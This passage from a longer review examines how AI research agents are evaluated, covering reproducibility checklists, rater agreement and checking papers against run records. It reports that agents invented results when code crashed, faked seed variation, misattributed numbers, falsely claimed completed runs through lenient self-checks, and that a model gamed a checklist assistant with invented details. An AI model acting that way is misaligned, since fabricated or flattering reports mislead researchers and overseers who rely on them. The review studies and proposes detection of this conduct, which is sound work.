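A true caveat is honest, but it can still take the place of work the agent should have done. Whether it does depends on what the work would have required. If a decisive test needs a thousand processors or data that nobody has collected, the agent can only report the gap. But if the test takes an afternoon and most of the budget is unused, the agent has chosen to leave the gap open. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the paper gives a reason, such as "We used our own version of the rival method because the public code did not run." An agent that had to write "we did not try the public code,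 although we had 60% of our budget left" would probably try the code instead.

An agent should narrow "no useful signal exists" to "none of the six statistics we tried was useful", because the narrower claim is true. But the question was how to build a working alarm, and the narrower claim doesn't help anyone build one. Africa noticed the same pattern in the personality project, where the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

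The set-up encouraged some of this. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had no answer worth publishing, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards a negative result. In a repeat of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made many of the same mistakes but used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Its experiments were small partly because it was short of money, though it had spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it scaled one up.

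*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan add that they are known for a position in the debate on self-improving AI, which could have influenced how they did the research. The evidence of unspent budgets comes directly from the logs, so it is less open to that influence than the team's diagnosis that the agents lacked creativity and judgment.

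### How reviewing can penalise candour

Nguyen and Africa's review form had a separate question about limitations and a reminder to reward candour, so they could praise the disclosure and still reject the research. A reviewer who only lists objections may treat an admitted weakness as another reason to reject the paper.

Agents in the 936-agent society described earlier founded a journal. According to Maier, referees there who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

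At those rates, an objection is almost no evidence that a paper is flawed. If half of all submissions are flawed, a paper that draws the objection has an 11 in 21 chance (52%) of being flawed, compared with 50% before review. Sixteen pairs of drafts are too few for a precise estimate, but they give little sign that the referees could tell flawed papers from corrected ones.

Reviewing only the text of a paper can reward agents for hiding problems. Suppose two agents each discover that some of their test images also appear in their training data. The first removes the duplicates, reports the lower accuracy and explains the change. The second keeps the duplicates and does not mention them. A referee who sees only the text may criticise the first paper for mentioning duplicates, even though they were removed, but cannot see the problem in the second, which also reports higher accuracy. If developers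 use these reviews to train agents or choose between drafts, they will favour the second agent's behaviour.

The same weakness makes another of the journal's figures hard to interpret. The journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions, which suggests the problem is common. But the true rate is lower if some of those flags were for weaknesses that the papers had already disclosed and allowed for.

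A text-only referee can still do better by comparing each limitation with the conclusion it affects. In the example, the referee would check whether the abstract gives the accuracy from before or after the agent removed the duplicate images. If it gives the lower figure, from after the removal, the agent has already dealt with the objection and the referee should drop it. The referee would need the code and data to confirm that the agent removed the images.

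## Scoring papers with reproducibility checklists

A *reproducibility checklist* is a fixed list of questions that authors answer about their own paper, such as whether it defines its error bars. Referees who read only the manuscript tend to react to what it contains, so they can easily overlook a missing error bar. Because every paper gets the same questions, the checklist should record an omission as a "No" that readers can find and count. But the answers are self-reported, and an agent can just as easily write false ones.

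### From 2019 to the current NeurIPS checklist

Researchers proposed the first widely used checklist for machine learning at the NeurIPS conference in late 2018, in response to recurring gaps in experimental method. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes its first full use. From May 2019, everyone who submitted a paper to NeurIPS had to answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item. For experimental results, the items included the exact number of evaluation runs, clearly defined error bars, an average with a measure of variation, and the range of settings tried.

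Authors marked error bars "not applicable" for 36% of submissions. Since 89% of submissions described how the authors ran their experiments, at least a quarter of all submissions had experiments but marked error bars "not applicable". About a third of reviewers found the checklist useful.

Pineau and colleagues left open how accurate the checklist answers were, but the answers about code can be partly checked against the reviewers' reports. About 40% of submissions reported including code, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of them. In the remaining cases, some answers may have been false and some reviewers may have missed the files.

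The current version, which NeurIPS (2026) includes in its template for papers, has 16 questions. Four of them bear most directly on negative results, variation and uncertainty:

| Question | What authors should provide | What they can still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Strong assumptions and the scope of the claims, for example if they used few datasets or few runs | Which conclusion each limitation affects |
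| Experimental settings | Data splits, training settings and how they chose them | How many settings they tried |
| Statistical significance | Error bars, confidence intervals or tests for the main claims, with the source of variation, the method of calculation, and whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error | The number of runs |
| Computing resources | The computing used per run and in total, and whether the project used more than the reported experiments needed | What the unreported experiments found |

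No question mentions seeds by name or directly replaces the 2019 item on the exact number of runs. That number matters even when the error bar is labeled, because a standard error of 0.5 points gives a 95% interval of about ±2.2 points with three runs but ±1.0 with thirty.

Failed experiments come up only in the guidance on computing. An agent could write "the whole project used three times as much computing as the reported experiments" and satisfy that guidance without revealing what failed. NeurIPS accepts papers whose main contribution is a negative result, but its reviewer guidelines require the result to be surprising and important, with an analysis that goes beyond observing that an experiment failed (NeurIPS, 2026). Most failed hypotheses would not qualify, so they would have to appear in papers about something else, where no question is directly about them.

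Authors may answer "No" if they justify it, for example because error bars would take too much computing. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its handbook that a "No" is typically not grounds for rejection. The conference does not allow agents as authors, so the people who submit an AI-written paper are responsible for its checklist.

The general instructions define "N/A" as either "not applicable" or "not available". "N/A" could therefore be the answer both for a theoretical paper and for a paper whose agent has lost its logs. The guidance on individual questions is narrower. For the question on statistical significance, "N/A" means that the paper has no experiments.

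### What Agents4Science required

Agents4Science, the 2025 conference for papers with AI first authors, required two checklists. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers adapted the first from NeurIPS and wrote the second to record how much of the research AI had done. Under the rules in Agents4Science's *AI Capabilities*, people could suggest ideas and check outputs, but the AI was supposed to write the code and text and make the figures.

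The second checklist divides a project into four stages: hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing. For each stage, authors choose a letter from A, where people did at least 95% of the work, to D, where AI did. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*, a public list, combines the letters into an autonomy score out of 12 and has a column for the results of an agent's code audit. Authors chose D for every stage in 23.3% of the 253 complete submissions and 14.9% of the accepted papers.

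Two papers that printed their completed checklists show how useful and how unreliable the answers can be. *LECTOR* (2025), which presents a method for scheduling vocabulary practice, answered "No" to the question on statistical significance and explained that it gave average results for simulated learners without error bars or confidence intervals. A reader can find this omission in seconds. But *LECTOR* also answered "Yes" when asked whether its claims matched its results, even though it claims "significant improvements" based on a 2.0% gain. It gave no reason for leaving out the error bars, although the experiment simulated 100 learners and the checklist described its computing needs as modest.

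Another question was about problems found with AI as a co-author, but the answer in LECTOR describes problems with the language model inside the paper's vocabulary software, such as its sensitivity to prompt wording. A rater who checked only whether there was text would count this question as answered.

*Mutual Wanting in Human--AI Interaction* (2025), a study of Reddit comments about chatbots, gives letters that contradict its explanations. The authors chose A for analysis and B for the other three stages, meaning that people did most of the work at every stage. But they wrote that AI had analysed all the data "without human contribution" and generated all the text. They probably read the scale backwards. If A counts as 0 and D as 3, for a maximum of 12, the paper's autonomy score is 3 with the letters they chose and 9 with the scale reversed. They also answered "Yes" on the accuracy of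 their claims and cited 11 types of user, but the discussion section mentions 10.

The Agents4Science questions on statistics were less demanding than the current NeurIPS ones. Under the guidance printed in LECTOR, authors should state the source of variation but need not say whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. The guidance does not mention failed experiments. Bianchi and colleagues report how authors answered the questions on AI involvement but not the ones on statistics. The conference published all the checklists, so someone could still count the statistics answers and compare them with the papers.

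### Turning a question into a measurement

NeurIPS asks whether a paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined or other appropriate information". This is a useful prompt for an author, but two people could apply it to the same paper and reach different answers. Anyone who wants to measure how often AI-written papers meet the requirement needs more exact rules, such as these:

| Decision | Rule for the question on error bars |
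|---|---|
| When does the question apply? | The paper claims that one method scores higher than another, and chance could affect the scores |
| What counts as a pass? | The paper gives the number of runs, what changed between them, and a named measure of spread or precision |
| Where must the evidence be? | Beside the result, in its caption, or in a passage that the main text points to |
| How do raters settle a disagreement? | Two raters score the paper separately and quote the passage they relied on, and a third decides if they differ |

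Raters should decide whether a checklist question applies, because authors can otherwise avoid a difficult one by marking it "not applicable". The rule on location matters most for AI raters that read only the extracted text of a paper, since they can miss error bars in a chart.

Raters may also need more than two possible answers. IJCAI, an international AI conference, rates each paper as a whole using defined categories of reproducibility. One category is for papers whose code or data are not yet available but whose descriptions would let an expert reproduce the main results once the code and data become available. A paper counts as irreproducible if its key details are unclear or if its authors withhold key resources without explanation.

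### Agreement between raters

If nearly every paper passes, two raters will agree most of the time even if they score carelessly. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Let pₒ be the share of papers on which the raters agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them passes a paper:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two raters apply two questions to the same 50 papers:

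| | Does the paper discuss its limitations? | Does it give the number of runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass it | 40 | 21 |
| Both fail it | 2 | 21 |
| Only the first passes it | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second passes it | 4 | 4 |
| Observed agreement, pₒ | 42 / 50 = 0.84 | 42 / 50 = 0.84 |
| Chance agreement, pₑ | 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79 | 0.50² + 0.50² = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.68 |

The raters agree on 84% of papers both times, but on limitations they do little better than chance. They probably need a clearer definition of a pass. They should calculate kappa from their original scores, because discussing the disagreements first would inflate it.

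Raters can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Two copies of one language model, for example, could agree on every paper because they make the same mistakes. Different models can disagree widely even when they follow the same instructions. On a scale from 1 to 6, the three AI reviewers at Agents4Science gave average scores of 2.30 (GPT-5), 3.0 (Claude Sonnet 4) and 4.23 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Bianchi and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.48 between the reviewers' scores, but this doesn't reflect the gap between their averages, because correlation would stay the same if one reviewer added two points to every score.

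### One paper, scored in full

Suppose an agent invents a way of distorting training images, compares it with a baseline on two datasets and writes a paper. A rater scores the paper on ten items. As described earlier, the rater checks whether the paper addresses each applicable item, whether its statement is adequate, and whether the run record supports that statement.

| Item | What the paper contains | Addressed | Adequate | Supported |
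|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Results of all planned tests | Accuracy rose on one dataset and fell on the other, with all scores given | Yes | Yes | Yes, they match the logs |
| 2. Number of runs | "Five seeds per method" | Yes | Yes | No, the logs show three |
| 3. What changed between runs | Initial weights and data order, with a fixed data split | Yes | Yes | Yes, the code does this |
| 4. Error bars | "± 0.4", with no explanation | Yes | No | – |
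| 5. Number of versions tried | Nothing | No | – | – |
| 6. Data used to choose the version | "We chose on validation data" | Yes | Yes | No, the script used test scores |
| 7. Tuning of the baseline | "We tuned the baseline carefully" | Yes | No | – |
| 8. Limits of the claim | "Future work will explore more datasets" | Yes | No | – |
| 9. Margin for a claim of no difference | Not applicable, as the paper makes no such claim | – | – | – |
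| 10. Reliability of an AI judge | Not applicable, as a script calculates accuracy | – | – | – |

Of the eight items that apply, the paper addresses seven (88%) and addresses four adequately (50%). The run record supports its statements on two (25%). The rater checks only adequate statements against the record, because a vague one such as "we tuned the baseline carefully" does not give enough detail to check.

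The scores depend heavily on how the rater treats the two inapplicable items. Counting those items as passes would raise the scores to 90%, 60% and 40%. If the agent could decide which items apply, it could also exclude items 4, 5, 7 and 8 and score 100% for both addressed and adequate statements.

A single total would hide the most serious problems. With one point for each "Yes", this paper gets 7 + 4 + 2 = 13 points out of 24. Another paper could also get 13 by addressing only five items, four of them adequately, with support in the record for all four. That paper would have no known false statements, while this one has two. One of the two concerns the choice of version by test score, which makes the main result look better than it is. This paper loses only one point for that false statement but two for an unlabelled error bar, which the agent could fix with a few words.

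Later researchers also can't use total scores to answer narrower questions. For example, the combined rigour score in Zhang and colleagues' study doesn't show how many of the 117 papers had error bars.

The three-part score also helps with a sentence such as "We report no error bars, because we ran one seed." The sentence addresses the item, and it is true if the logs show one run. But it is inadequate support for a claim that the new method beats the baseline, because you can't tell from one seed how much either score varies. A checklist that scores only honesty would pass this paper, even though the agent still needs to run more seeds or withdraw the claim.

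### The checklist assistant at NeurIPS 2024

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could check authors' checklist answers. Before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline, volunteers could upload a paper with its completed checklist. For each of the 15 questions, GPT-4 received the authors' answer and justification, the checklist guidance and up to 15,000 words of the paper. It wrote comments and gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Authors saw "needs improvement" for the two lower scores, and reviewers never saw the results.

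The team received 234 submissions of 184 distinct papers. Of the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using the assistant, about 70% found it useful and 70% planned to make changes. In 52 written comments about problems, 20 authors called the assistant inaccurate and 14 called it too strict. Authors commonly complained that it asked for material already in the paper. The assistant could not examine figures, tables or linked code, where error bars and run counts often appear.

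The assistant also marked every submission "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half of the submissions on 12 or more. Authors may have found the comments helpful, but such strict scores are a poor way to separate careful papers from careless ones.

Authors submitted 40 of the papers more than once and rewrote at least one justification for 39 of these. Three changed their answer on error bars from "No" to "Yes", but the study did not establish whether they had added error bars or only reinterpreted the question. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. The assistant's score improved for 13% of questions with a new justification and fell for 5%. When authors changed neither the answer nor the justification, the score improved for 7% and fell for 12%, so some of the changes were probably noise in the assistant's scoring.

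Goldberg and colleagues then tried to game the assistant. They had another model, GPT-4o, use the assistant's feedback to rewrite the justifications in three attempts, without changing the paper, and keep the highest-scoring version for each question. They then had the assistant score those versions again, so the results do not simply reflect the luckiest of three scores.

Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The rewritten justifications included a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and a placeholder web address for the code. The assistant gave both inventions full marks, even though it could have checked the paper's text for the hardware. The reported confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat three scores for each of the 234 submissions as 702 independent results.

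GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so a newer assistant would probably catch more contradictions between a checklist and a paper. But it still could not determine from the manuscript alone whether an agent ran five seeds or three.

### Later trials

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit that combined a checklist with an agent that runs the submitted code. Authors at the STAI-X 2026 conference filled in a row for each experimental table or figure in the main text, giving the command that produces the result, the expected output and running time, how closely a new run should match, and whether the supplied code could reproduce all, part or none of it. This is more precise than one "Yes" for a whole paper, because a paper can contain both a reproducible table and an irreproducible figure.

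The agent examined 133 results in 36 papers. After human review, the organisers sent authors 20 requests for clarification or repair and eventually closed all 20, though some results remained unreproduced. Whether a check succeeded did not reliably show whether authors needed to act. The agent judged that 68 of the 85 unsuccessful checks required no action from authors, often because of limits on time or data, while 3 of the 48 successful checks did require action.

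Dong and colleagues also measured how much the authors' answers influenced the agent. They repeated the audit on the ten papers that had received requests, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent asked for action on 68 of 117 assessments (58%) with the answers and on 84 of 117 (72%) without them.

The answers may have prevented unnecessary requests, for example by explaining that private data were unavailable. They may also have led the agent to drop valid concerns, as the rewritten justifications did in 2024. The comparison can't distinguish these effects because nobody established independently which requests were justified. The 117 assessments also cover only 39 results from papers that already had problems, with each result assessed three times.

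The journal *Science* is trying the reverse, with AI filling in the checklist. UKSG's *AAAS expands DataSeer partnership to automate research reporting for Science* describes a six-month pilot in which AI generates reporting checklists from submitted manuscripts. This saves authors work and applies the questions consistently. But a checklist generated from the manuscript can't add anything that the authors left out, such as a failed experiment or the number of versions they tried.

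Benchmarks have begun to check AI-written papers against fixed items too. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each worked on tasks linked to 15 papers, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed integrity checks, most often because the paper did not match its code. All 135 also failed a separate rubric for their research topic. That overall result can't distinguish one agent from another, but individual items can still show where they differ. For example, 120 submissions did not meet the method requirements, while 83 missed the scientific targets.

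### Can agents learn to tick the boxes?

Agents trained or selected for checklist scores may learn to write the expected answers without doing the work. The 2024 gaming test showed how easily a model can do this. Similarly, the research agent built by Miyai and colleagues invented ablations when an AI reviewer asked for more.

Even a truthful "Yes" can hide weak statistics. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that agents can now calculate p-values automatically, but that deciding whether a test is suitable, has enough power and corrects for multiple comparisons is not automated. *Mutual Wanting in Human--AI Interaction* justified its "Yes" on statistical significance partly with a p-value of 0.0312. If that was one of 20 tests, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0025 and the result would not pass. The checklist did not require the paper to report the number of tests.

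Fixed questions are still useful because an agent that has left something out must either admit it or make a specific false statement. Without the question on error bars, readers of LECTOR would have had to notice for themselves that there were none. If LECTOR had answered "Yes", anyone could have checked the paper and found the answer false. Fixed questions also let researchers compare agents, or versions of one agent, on specific practices such as reporting the number of runs.

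As agents learn what a checklist requires, they will address nearly every item, and the share of items addressed will no longer distinguish one paper from another. The share of answers that the run record supports is harder to raise by rewriting, and raters can discourage false answers without checking every one. Suppose three of an agent's ten answers are false and a rater checks two at random. The chance of missing all three is (7 / 10) × (6 / 9), or 47%, so the rater has a 53% chance of catching at least one. Over five such papers, that chance rises to 98%.

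## Checking the paper against the record of the runs

A research agent can write a methods section, a results table and error bars for an experiment that crashed, and nothing on the page will look unusual. *Manuscript-only review*, which judges a paper from its text, tables and figures, has little chance of catching this. *Record-based review* also uses the code, logs and output files in the run record.

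Suppose a paper reports that a new method, trained with five seeds, averages 84.1% accuracy and that an ablation confirms why it works. At least four different faults could make this report false:

| Fault | What the run record contains | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Invented number | No run produced 84.1 | Run the experiment or remove the number |
| Misattributed number | 84.1 is the baseline's accuracy, or the score of one seed | Print the right number |
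| Method unlike the code | 84.1 is correct, but the code trains a simpler method | Describe the method that ran, or build the one described |
| Experiment that never ran | No script or log for the ablation | Run the ablation or delete the claim |

An agent can correct a misattributed number from files it already has, but replacing an invented one may take weeks of new experiments. When a paper reports genuine runs selectively, every number may still be real and correctly described.

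### Results for experiments that failed

Early systems often invented results. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) describes a test of the first version of The AI Scientist, run with GPT-4o on a simple program that recommends films. Five of its twelve ideas failed because of coding errors. The other seven became papers, and four of those contained incorrect or invented numbers. The results sections gave no confidence intervals or p-values.

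One of the seven concerned cross-validation, in which a researcher divides the data into parts and tests on each in turn. The planned experiment compared versions with two, three, four and five parts, but the agent's code used two every time. The agent also did not re-run the standard method for comparison. Its own method then appeared to perform better, although by design it could only save computing. Beel and colleagues recommended that research agents release full logs of their work, including abandoned runs.

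*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 machine learning research tasks from conference workshops and chose ten of them for experiments, which the coding agent Claude Code carried out with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. This is the source of the widely cited figure that about 80% of agents' experimental results were fabricated or invalid. With only ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%, so the figure is best read as showing only that such results were common in early 2025.

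The logs show how this happened. When a program crashed or needed software that the agent could not install, the agent often generated simulated results instead of reporting the failure. It did so even when its instructions prohibited fabrication.

Human reviewers, who mostly read the papers, caught some invented numbers because they were implausible. One noticed a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored close to 0.5. The AI judges could also inspect the code and logs, and they caught more. Someone who reads only the text can't detect invented numbers that look plausible.

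In a separate check, Chen and colleagues examined ten papers from Claude Code's pipeline and ten from The AI Scientist's second version. In each set, more than half of the papers contained faked results, and more than half described methods that the code did not implement, such as reinforcement learning in a project that used none.

### The same papers with and without their files

By 2026 the rates differed greatly between agents. The 117 papers discussed earlier came from Zhang and colleagues' ResearchArena project, in which Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6), Codex (with GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (with Kimi K2.5) each wrote three papers in each of 13 computer science fields. Eight of the fields were in machine learning, and the rest included compilers and operating systems.

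Each paper went through three kinds of review. An automated reviewer from Stanford read only the manuscript. The three coding agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results. Finally, two members of the team inspected each paper, its files and all the reviews.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the manuscript alone (0 to 10) | 4.93 | 5.45 | 4.24 |
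| Average score with the run record | 4.51 | 4.60 | 3.38 |
| Paper does not match the record | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Experiments depart from the plan or the paper | 21% | 18% | 33% |
| Underpowered experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |

The reviewers changed along with their access to the files, so we can't attribute the fall in scores to the files alone. Claude Code's lead over Codex is more informative. It was half a point when the reviewer saw only the manuscript, and less than a tenth of a point when reviewers had the files.

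Zhang and colleagues' category of "fabricated results" includes numbers that differ from the result files, components missing from the code, and settings that differ from the configuration. The 77% for Kimi Code, about 30 of its 39 papers, therefore covers papers with any such mismatch, not just those with invented numbers. The two inspectors worked jointly, so it is unknown how often they would have agreed independently.

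Codex kept its papers accurate partly by attempting less. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often called its studies pilots. One tested a single pretrained image model on CIFAR-10. Codex's papers rarely contradicted their files, but four in ten had too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

All three agents had an honest way to report unfinished work, since they were instructed to leave a short file explaining why they had skipped an experiment. They were also required to make every printed number match the results and asked to report negative results honestly.

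#### Invented runs with invented variation

A Kimi Code paper on adapting image models to new conditions shows why a checker may have to read the code as well as the results. The agent typed target scores into the program, which generated each run's "results" by drawing random numbers around those targets, without using any model's output.

A standard deviation from such runs measures only how much noise the agent told the program to add. But it would look like real variation between seeds, and someone who checked the paper against the output files could find that they matched. The paper also described analyses that had no code or log.

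Reviewers with access to the files may still not use them well. A Claude Code paper on compilers claimed to cover 87 benchmarks, but its files supported only 20. The three AI reviewers with access to those files still gave it an average score of 5.33, above Claude Code's overall average. They either missed the discrepancy or forgave it, although numbers that did not match the results were grounds for automatic rejection under their guidelines.

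Scores could drop sharply when reviewers had the files as well as the manuscript. A Kimi Code paper on privacy in compressed models scored 5.3 from its manuscript, then 0 from all three reviewers who had the files. On their scale, 0 is for work that is trivial, wrong or fabricated.

#### Credit for honest-looking negative results

Zhang and colleagues found that the reviewer that saw only the manuscript rewarded papers for openly reporting negative results but did not check whether the experiments supported those results. The AI reviewers with access to the files also treated this openness as a strength, and the human inspectors thought human reviewers would not.

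The study does not give the size of this effect, but its list of titles and scores allows a rough estimate. Nine of the 117 titles mention a negative result or negative study. The three by Claude Code averaged 5.97 when scored on the manuscript alone, half a point above that agent's overall average. The five by Codex averaged 4.94, almost exactly its usual score, and the one by Kimi Code scored slightly above average. Nine papers are too few to show that negative results generally earn higher scores, and the three Claude Code papers may just have been better.

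Even a small bonus for candour would reward the wrong thing, because an agent that learns that candour scores well could write up broken runs as negative findings. A reviewer without the code could not tell these from real negative findings.

### An integrity check on nine agents

*Into the Unknown* tested newer agents against a stricter standard. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and described what a good answer would need. Nine agents wrote a paper on each of the 15 problems, with no time limit and up to five rounds to review and continue their work.

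The problems are in computational science. Three are classed as scientific machine learning and a few others involve trained models, but the rest come from areas such as plasma physics and quantum computing, so the failure rates may not carry over to ordinary machine learning papers.

An AI judge, GPT-6-Astra, checked each paper against its files four times. As mentioned earlier, 114 of the 135 papers failed. The last three columns count the papers with each fault, and one paper can have several:

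| Agent | Papers that passed, of 15 | Individual checks passed | Paper and code differ | Numbers contradict the record | False claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 13 | 13 | 9 |
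| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| All agents | 21 | 71.6% | 90 | 85 | 68 |

The headline figure counts a paper only if it passed all of its roughly 18 checks. An agent that passed each check 95% of the time, independently, would still fail on about 60% of its papers. If passing 90% of the checks is enough, GPT-6-Astra rises to 13 papers and the next two agents to nine each. The other six agents still have none, so a single stray detail per paper does not explain their failures.

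Papers that reported their runs accurately did not always have adequate statistics. At least 46 papers fell into a category that includes inadequate statistical support. Four of them were by GPT-6-Astra, although none of its papers had numbers that contradicted the evidence.

Required files or records were missing or inadequate in 128 of the 135 papers. These included training logs for each seed, a timestamped plan written before the evaluation, and a record of attempted work. Without logs for each seed, nobody can confirm that a reported spread came from real runs. Readers also need the record of attempts to correct for the number of versions tried, and the dated plan to tell whether the agent set its margin for "no difference" in advance.

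#### A completion check that copied the mistake

Some false claims of completed work began with a poor self-check. *Into the Unknown* examined the logs of 64 projects and found overly lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but the program that launched the experiments included only one of the two settings.

The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of expected runs from the launching program instead of the original plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent trusted this result in later reviews. To find the gap, it needed to compare the finished runs with the plan, which it already had in its files.

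### Invented or misattributed?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined the judgments from *Into the Unknown* to see whether "fabrication" usually meant that agents had made up numbers. Checks that the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, checks that numbers could be traced to a source failed 38%, and checks for results typed directly into the code failed only 1%. In a typical failure, a paper claimed 400 passes through the training data, but the logs showed 320.

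They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results:

| Label | Count |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result that the paper describes | 158 |
| In the files, but only for a different experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| Not in the available files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) existed somewhere in the agent's files. Easily traced numbers were overrepresented in the sample, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. Of the six numbers missing from the files, some were quoted from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving the results, so they were not necessarily invented.

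Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is the main problem in this benchmark, but the count alone is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The files contain so many numbers that an invented one would often match one of them by chance. In a separate test, the team slightly altered the last digits of reported numbers to create values that were certainly wrong, and about 87% of these also matched something in the files. An agent that made up plausible results could therefore produce much the same pattern.

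The individual cases are more convincing. One paper credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline, which is hard to explain as a coincidence. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the matching entry was the time a step took, 1.57 seconds. In that case, the agent may have copied the wrong number or invented one that happened to match.

Agents would misattribute real results much less often if developers had a program insert values directly from labelled result files, so that the writing model never retyped them. This would not help with the Kimi Code paper whose result files were invented.

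### How a program traces a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a claim checker to test whether a printed number belongs to the result that the paper describes. It uses fixed rules and no language model:

1. The checker collects numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It stores the words around each one, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.
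2. It lists candidate sources, which are the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, together with their labels and file names. It ignores the paper, the code and the agent's notes, since a number typed there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It keeps the candidates that round to the printed number. For example, 0.0804 matches 8.04%. It drops candidates from bulk data, such as long lists of raw values.
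4. It scores how well the words around the printed number match the words attached to each candidate.
5. It repeats the search with ten *decoys*, which are false versions of the number with slightly different final digits.

The context score in the fourth step is:

score = (words in common) / (√(words in either) × √(words around the printed number))

If nine words surround the printed number, five describe the candidate and three appear in both lists, there are 11 different words and the score is 3 / (√11 × √9), or 0.30. Dividing by the square root of the combined word count lowers the score of long, generic labels that overlap with almost everything.

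The checker certifies a number only if its best score is at least 0.12 and beats the best score of every decoy. In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in a result file, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. The decoys ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, and none scored as high, so the checker certified the number.

Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result. A human annotator also concluded that the number came from the wrong source.

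The context score and the decoys catch different errors. With the context score alone, 92% of the checker's certifications were correct, and adding the decoy test did not change this. But the decoy test cut the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. This matters most if an agent has invented a number close to a real one.

### Why "not verified" does not mean false

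Across all the labelled results, the checker certified 85 numbers, and annotators judged 78 of them traceable. On papers set aside for a final test, it was right about 27 of 29. However, it certified only 23% of the results in those papers, after correcting for how the team chose the sample. Applied to 100 typical results, the rates from that test give roughly this outcome:

| | Traceable | Not traceable |
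|---|---|---|
| Certified | 22 | 1 |
| Not certified | 44 | 33 |

A reader who treated every uncertified number as false would wrongly reject 44 results to catch 33 bad ones. These estimates come from only 60 results in eight papers, so the exact split is uncertain, but most uncertified numbers in the larger development sample were also traceable.

The checker can miss correct numbers for three reasons. When a sentence reports several results, many of its words are irrelevant to any given one, which lowers the context score. A table of similar experiments may contain neighbouring values whose labels match equally well. A log line with a generic label sometimes outranks the right entry.

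A language model can recover many of these. Given the same text and the best three candidates, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised about 95% of the traceable numbers. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. On the data not used for tuning, they were right about 51 of the 52 numbers they both accepted. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the checker certify what it can and a language model sort the rest for human review.

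The checker skips whole numbers, so it would miss the error if a paper reported ten seeds when the agent ran nine. A certificate confirms only that a recorded result supports the number, not that the experiment was sound, so the checker could certify invented scores if a program wrote them to a clearly labelled results file.

The team ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark's papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. The true share of traceable numbers may be higher. The GPT-6-Astra average covers only four papers, because the rest were too large to process or otherwise unavailable.

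Claude Opus 5.5 stands out because the AI judge rated its integrity highly, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge averaged only 2.4 traceability checks per paper, so it may have checked a few correct headline results and missed problems elsewhere. However, some of the uncertified numbers were traceable, so the team would need to label more of this agent's work to find out whether the judge missed problems.

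### A different judge

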